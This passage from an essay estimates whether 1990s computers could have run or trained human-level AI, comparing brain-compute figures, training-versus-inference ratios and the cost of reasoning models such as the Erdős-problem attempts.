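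The trend that Ngo mentioned doesn't settle whether a home computer could run a human-level mind. If the requirement kept falling 44-fold every seven years, it would drop from 10¹⁴ to 10 million FLOP/s in about 30 years, well within Yudkowsky's hundred years. But OpenAI had measured the compute needed to train a network to recognise images, while Yudkowsky was talking about the compute needed to run a mind. The trend must also stop somewhere, and nobody knows whether it would stop before the requirement was low enough for a home computer.

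### Jacob Cannell's objections

The AI writer Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limits of efficiency, which leaves little room for a superintelligence to improve on it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he disputes Yudkowsky's argument that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires and that its software is unlikely to be perfect either. A reply quotes Cannell's view that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. If that is true, no program could do on a 286 what Yudkowsky imagined.

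The argument about energy has little bearing on old computers, whichever side is right. A brain could waste nearly all its energy and still need 10¹⁴ operations a second, because each operation may use far more energy than necessary. For Yudkowsky to be right about old computers, the brain's software must be inefficient by a factor of millions. His main evidence is that evolution has had much less time to improve general intelligence than to improve older parts of the body.

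Cannell's criticism of Byrnes was mostly about memory. He thought training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips instead of one, because one chip could not hold enough. As Byrnes understood him, compressing a brain's knowledge into a small space would greatly increase the arithmetic needed to use it. A printed multiplication table, for example, takes up more space than the rule for multiplying, but looking up an answer takes one step.

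Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get this benefit from its enormous number of synapses. He supposed that one thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, which comes to 3 × 10¹² operations at his upper bound. He estimated that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so GPT-3 seemed to need a tenth as many operations for the same amount of thinking. But the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for the two passes gives about 10¹² for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three, too small to mean much when the inputs are this rough.

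A commenter on Byrnes's post, apparently Cannell, accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic spikes a second but thought that simulating them on GPUs would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. GPUs are fast only when they multiply dense matrices, and at least 90% of the entries in a matrix of the brain's connections would be zero. The GPUs would also spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so the simulation would need about 100 RTX 4090s.

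This objection is weaker for a 1995 PC, which handles numbers one at a time and can skip the zeros. Cannell has also pointed out that older processors could fetch numbers from memory almost as fast as they calculated with them. The disagreement about memory matters much more, because at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, storing the mind would take 100,000 one-gigabyte disks.

### Twenty to one, or several hundred million to one

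Byrnes also compared the computing needed to train a mind with the computing needed to run it. A brain computes at roughly the same rate throughout life, so turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. He cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the future of AI, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes believed that Karnofsky had extrapolated from language models.

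The two figures differ by a factor of about ten million. The estimates of 6ND for training and 2N for each token help to explain why. If a model writes R tokens in a year, then

training compute ÷ one year's inference compute = 6ND / 2NR = 3D / R.

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 140,000 times as much compute as running it for a year at ten tokens a second. For that ratio to reach 300 million at the same writing speed, the model would need about 2,000 times as much training text.

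The size of the network cancels out of the ratio, so a large network that learns from little experience can have a low ratio. The commenter who was apparently Cannell described the brain as such a network, because it can add synapses easily but has little time to learn, whereas developers have plenty of text but must spend heavily on memory. Carl Shulman has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop much sooner because they die. Byrnes saw some truth in this but doubted that it was the main reason, partly because people's skills often stop improving long before they die.

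The figure of 20 leaves out evolution, which produced the brain's design over a vast number of earlier lives, much as research produces the design of an AI system. If evolution also built in a great deal of detailed knowledge, AI developers would have to reproduce that knowledge too, and the true ratio would be much higher. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error.

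The ratio matters because the rescue argument assumes that running a mind takes far less compute than training it. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of life take about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 6ND estimate for Meta's final training of Llama 3.2 1B. ASCI Red would have needed nearly 1,900 years to do that much computation. Byrnes's extra factor of 100 would cut that to about 19 years.

The same holds for Yudkowsky's imaginary home computer. If a 1995 PC could run a mind at human speed, and the mind learned as people do, the same PC could train it from scratch in about 20 years. A PC too slow to run the mind would also be too slow to train it. The rescue argument only helps when a machine can run a program that it could not have trained, so it would make little difference in either case.

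Training might still need more memory than running. Byrnes added in 2024 that a mind may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case one of them turns out to be true. After training, developers could discard most of these ideas and compress the rest into a much smaller network. Yudkowsky's program could be a compressed mind that was written or trained on a larger machine. That would restore some of the difference between what training and running require.

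### A mind that learns while it runs

A compressed mind might have trouble learning anything new. The parameters of today's language models normally stay fixed while people use them. A model can use information from earlier in a conversation, but a person who worked like this couldn't form lasting memories.

Byrnes considers continuous learning essential to real AGI. He thinks people's main advantage over AI is that they can figure out how to do a task they don't know how to do at first. If he is right, loading a finished set of parameters from a reel of tape would not be enough to run a human-level mind on an old computer. The computer would also have to keep changing the parameters, as training does.

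For a network like today's, learning from every token would triple the arithmetic from 2N to 6N operations. It would also require memory for the corrections, which a PC that could barely hold the parameters would not have. Inference compute and training compute would then be hard to separate, because the same operations would produce the answer and improve the network.

The extra work might be small. Byrnes guesses that the brain updates its less likely ideas less than 1% of the time, and he thinks the cortex changes itself only when something surprises or confuses it. Estimates based on the brain already include this work, since they count the activity of a brain that learns as it thinks, so the estimate of 116 days for one second of thought would stay the same.

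A mind that couldn't learn would not be the "human-equivalent" intelligence that Yudkowsky described, because people can spend years mastering a new subject. Some people would accept one anyway, since a program that could answer any question as well as an expert would be very useful even if it forgot the conversation by the next day.

### Whether researchers could have found it in 1995

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes returned to an old scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that rapidly becomes superintelligent. He expects this to come from a new kind of AI, not from language models, and predicts that it will need "frighteningly little training compute" by today's standards. He also thinks very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, will be needed to take this AI from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent.

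If 30 person-years were all the work required, a university department in 1995 could have done it. But Byrnes starts counting when the new approach already works to some extent but still looks irrelevant. His figure excludes all the earlier research, including the decades of neuroscience and machine learning he draws on. An amount of compute that is "frighteningly little" compared with today's training runs could also be far more than any 1995 computer could supply.

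Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* were unconvinced. One argued that many of the reasons for expecting gradual progress, including several of Christiano's, apply to any kind of AI and not only to language models. Another complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the controversial claims. A third, who had modelled parts of the brain below the cortex, suggested that AGI would probably be a language model with some extra parts. In that case, it would still need the compute used to train the language model.

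Yudkowsky has given a reason to think that ideas held neural networks back more than hardware did. He told Ngo that for a long time even a big network "just wouldn't work" if it had more than a few layers. Training sends a correction backwards through the layers, and each layer can shrink or enlarge it. If each one halves it, only about a millionth is left after 20 layers. In about 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov got round this by training the layers one at a time to find good starting values. The method didn't require a new kind of computer, so in principle somebody could have tried it earlier. Ngo replied that this didn't fit his impression of what had held the field back, and they didn't settle the question in that conversation.

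Even a researcher who had the right idea might not have recognised it on a small machine, since some improvements show their full benefit only at large scale, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests. Byrnes is more hopeful about small experiments because people run far more of them than large ones, so he thinks a startup or a university group could well be the first to find a much better method. But he was writing about groups with modern graphics chips, and a single RTX 4090 is nearly 80 times as fast as ASCI Red.

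## Reasoning models, which are expensive to run as well as to train

The rescue argument assumes that running a trained model takes little compute, which is true for a chatbot's reply of a few hundred tokens. Since late 2024, however, much of the progress in language models has come from reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. A computer that can barely produce a short reply may be far too slow to run these models usefully.

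Training takes far more arithmetic than any single answer. Even a 20,000-token answer from Llama 3.2 1B takes less than a billionth of the arithmetic that Meta used to train the model. But an old machine running the model has to do all the arithmetic for the answer, and a reasoning model needs much more of it.

### Long chains and many attempts

A language model generates each token in one pass, and every pass takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic. If it has to multiply two large numbers and give only the result, it must finish in a few passes. Writing out the intermediate products first adds passes that can use those products, so the total arithmetic grows with the number of steps. The extra steps can also allow the model to correct a mistake or try another approach.

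Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. This uses compute inefficiently, since thousands of tokens of work may reveal only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as it does from predicting text.

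A model can also use more compute by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and three hundred give 95%. If the chance on each attempt is zero, extra attempts don't help. Somebody still has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy for a computer program that must pass certain tests and hard for an essay.

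Making separate attempts at a problem would have suited 1990s home computers better than training would have, because each PC could have worked alone. But every PC would have needed its own copy of the model.

### What a hard problem cost in 2026

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

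GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. One solution took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. At $300 per attempt and two successes in 68, a solution would cost about $10,000 on average. However, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, rather than $300, because the testing software had used too low a price for Astra's tokens.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. It solved three more problems:

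| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. Repeated attempts clearly helped with problems 548 and 571. On 56 of the others, Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt on those was probably below 2%.

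Part of the cost comes from writing the proofs in Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines in Lean. Other people have since solved more of the problems, some without Epoch AI's budget limits. Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

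OpenAI hasn't published Astra's size, but the price allows a rough estimate of how much computation it used. At $2 per chip-hour, $247 would rent an H100 for about 120 hours, which at 25% utilisation is 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If half the price is profit and the chips reach only 5% of their peak when generating text, the estimate falls to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a model of GPT-2's ability with nanochat's January 2026 recipe takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is between the two estimates. Astra may therefore have used about as much computation to settle one conjecture as nanochat needs to train an entire model.

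ASCI Red would have needed between three months and two and a half years for that one proof, and a Pentium II between 1,000 and 10,000 years, even if the model had fitted in memory. The rescue argument therefore fails for this kind of ability on a home PC, even if the trained model is supplied.

### Working longer instead of training more

A less trained model can sometimes match a better one by working longer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the rate of exchange before the first reasoning models appeared. They studied methods such as repeated attempts, searching ahead in games and removing unneeded parameters, and arrived at these rough figures:

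| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

They excluded tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. They had seen the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics.

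This exchange could have helped a 1990s laboratory with training, its biggest difficulty. ASCI Red would have needed about 2,000 years for the final training of Llama 3.2 1B. Dividing that by 1,000 to 10,000 gives a run of ten weeks to two years. An answer equivalent to 200 tokens from the full model would then take ASCI Red 10 hours to 4 days, and a Pentium II at peak speed 4 to 44 years. These figures are optimistic, because Villalobos and Atkinson found that the possible saving from repeated attempts grows with model size, and Llama 3.2 1B is small. The method would also work only for problems whose answers a computer could check.

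A home PC needs the opposite exchange, more training in return for cheaper running. Researchers have found that a language model's error L depends on its number of parameters N and its training tokens D roughly as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E, A, B, a and b are constants measured in experiments. Training compute is T = 6ND and compute per token is I = 2N, so N = I/2 and D = T/3I. Substituting these gives

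L = E + A(I/2)^(−a) + B(T/3I)^(−b)

Making I smaller increases the middle term, and more training can compensate only by shrinking the last term. If the middle term alone is larger than the error the developer can accept, no amount of training text will help. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that a developer could cut the compute needed for each token to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much compute in training.

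More recent results also show that inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. In every period the paper examines, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

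He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more on the harder tests. Substituting inference compute for training compute therefore tends to fail on hard problems, where it would be most valuable, and a small model may work longer on them and still get them wrong.

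Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues that suggests one reason for this. Below a critical size, a network cannot learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the useful range of the exchange as "often a few orders of magnitude" (powers of ten).

### Whether the cost of reasoning will last

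Ord argues that recent progress depends mainly on longer and more expensive answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model that he assumed it was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and estimated what it would have scored with answers as short as the earlier model's. He attributed the difference between that score and the earlier model's to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

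| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Answers had up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord estimates that the extra training for the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the total training cost but multiplied the cost of running them at full ability by 30. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he calculated from OpenAI's charts that matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He concluded that reasoning models improve mainly by having more time to solve a problem rather than by becoming more intelligent.

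Ord found similar signs in the cost of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. He divided the cost of each task by the time a person would take to do it. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true figure could be several times lower.

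Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, but argues that the cost of a given ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five in a year. Epoch AI's overall estimate is very roughly five to ten times a year. Epoch AI also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because he had to read it from a few points on charts without numbers on one axis.

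The two positions are compatible because Ord describes the best models available at a given time, while Epoch AI describes the falling price of abilities that earlier models already had. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in historical prices. A given level of performance became cheaper very quickly, but much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. The speed of the price decline is uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a factor of 73 a year, and his weighted averages range from 27 to 32,000, depending on whether he includes a group of results distorted by o1, the first reasoning model.

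Epoch AI's argument is the more encouraging one for old computers, though they would benefit from smaller models and shorter answers but not from cheaper modern chips. If the amount of arithmetic alone fell fivefold every year, Astra's $247 proof would take about a month on a Pentium II in six or seven years. The model would also have to shrink enough to fit on the PC, and Epoch AI expects that models below some size will lack strong general ability, however their developers train them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do better on tests than in real use.

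### A month of reasoning on a Pentium II

A much smaller example shows what a long answer would involve on a 1998 home PC. At EXO Labs' estimated speed of 0.0093 tokens a second for Llama 3.2 1B, a chain of 20,000 tokens takes

20,000 ÷ 0.0093 ≈ 2.15 million seconds, or 25 days.

The model also has to store intermediate results for every token it has written. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and each stores two lists of 512 numbers per token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the total is

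20,000 × 16 × 2 × 512 × 2 bytes ≈ 655 MB,

five times the PC's 128 MB of memory. Quantising these numbers to 4 bits would reduce the total to 164 MB, which is still too much.

The computer could keep the stored numbers on disk, but it would have to read them again for each new token. Averaged over the whole chain, it would read about 330 MB per token, which takes 33 seconds at 10 MB a second. The attention arithmetic would add about 40 seconds per token at the speed the Pentium II reached with llama2.c. Together, the disk reads and the arithmetic would increase the wait from 25 days to about six weeks.

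Llama 3.2 1B is not a reasoning model, so it would need further training before it could make good use of 20,000 tokens. ASCI Red could have generated that many in perhaps half an hour, plus the time its nodes needed to exchange results, even with its processors waiting for memory most of the time. The rescue argument therefore still works for a small model that reasons at length on a large 1990s machine.

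### Whether a slow answer is good enough

Someone could reply that thinking slowly is still thinking. A program that reasons correctly on a modern chip would go through the same steps on a Pentium II and reach the same conclusion, however long each step took.

A small experiment supports part of this reply. *Can You Train a Computer?*, by a machine-learning researcher who publishes as dimitrisp, describes a transformer with 4.9 million parameters that learned to carry out one step of a very simple programming language. Feeding each output back in as the next input executes a whole program. The model was trained only on single steps, but it got more than 99.5% of about 800 test runs right, on programs for tasks such as division and Fibonacci numbers. Finding the square root of 100 took 61 steps. So a small network can carry out a long computation if it has enough time.

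The experiment also shows that more time is not enough by itself. The network had only 32 memory cells, each holding a number between −128 and 127, and running it for more steps would not have added memory. Somebody also had to write the programs. Errors accumulate over a long chain, too. If each step is right 99.99% of the time, a chain of 20,000 steps has only a 14% chance of containing no mistake, so a model that reasons at length must be able to find and correct its own errors.

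Another problem with the reply is that it applies equally to much older computers. Given enough storage, any general-purpose computer can eventually carry out any computation that a modern one can. If speed doesn't matter, a 1950 computer with enough tape was as adequate for AI as one from 1977 or 1995, so naming a date adds nothing. But McCarthy said that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough", which implies some limit on how long an answer may take.

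The limit is stricter for some claims than for others. Andreessen spoke of talking to our computers, so the hardware would have to keep up with a conversation, at about one token a second for typing and three for speech. Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 specified human speed, which is at least as demanding. McCarthy's claim is less demanding, because a machine that took an hour to answer a question that a person answers in a minute could still reasonably count as intelligent, if the answer came in time to be useful.

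How soon an answer is needed depends on the problem. A robot has to recognise an obstacle before hitting it. At the other extreme, Astra took 27 hours to disprove the first of the Erdős problems, a conjecture dating from 1931. The answer would still have been well worth having if it had taken a thousand times as long, about three years.

Even for problems like that, there is a limit to how long a computation is worth running, because computers improve. The 2011 laptop described earlier ran a model several times larger than Llama 3.2 1B at about 200 times EXO Labs' estimated speed for the Pentium II. A 20-year computation started on the Pentium II in 1998 would have finished in 2018. Someone who waited for the 2011 laptop could have done the same work in about five weeks.

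Slow answers also make it harder to develop the program. At 25 days per answer, a researcher with one Pentium II could have tested about 15 long chains a year. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and a million of them at that speed would take 68,000 years.
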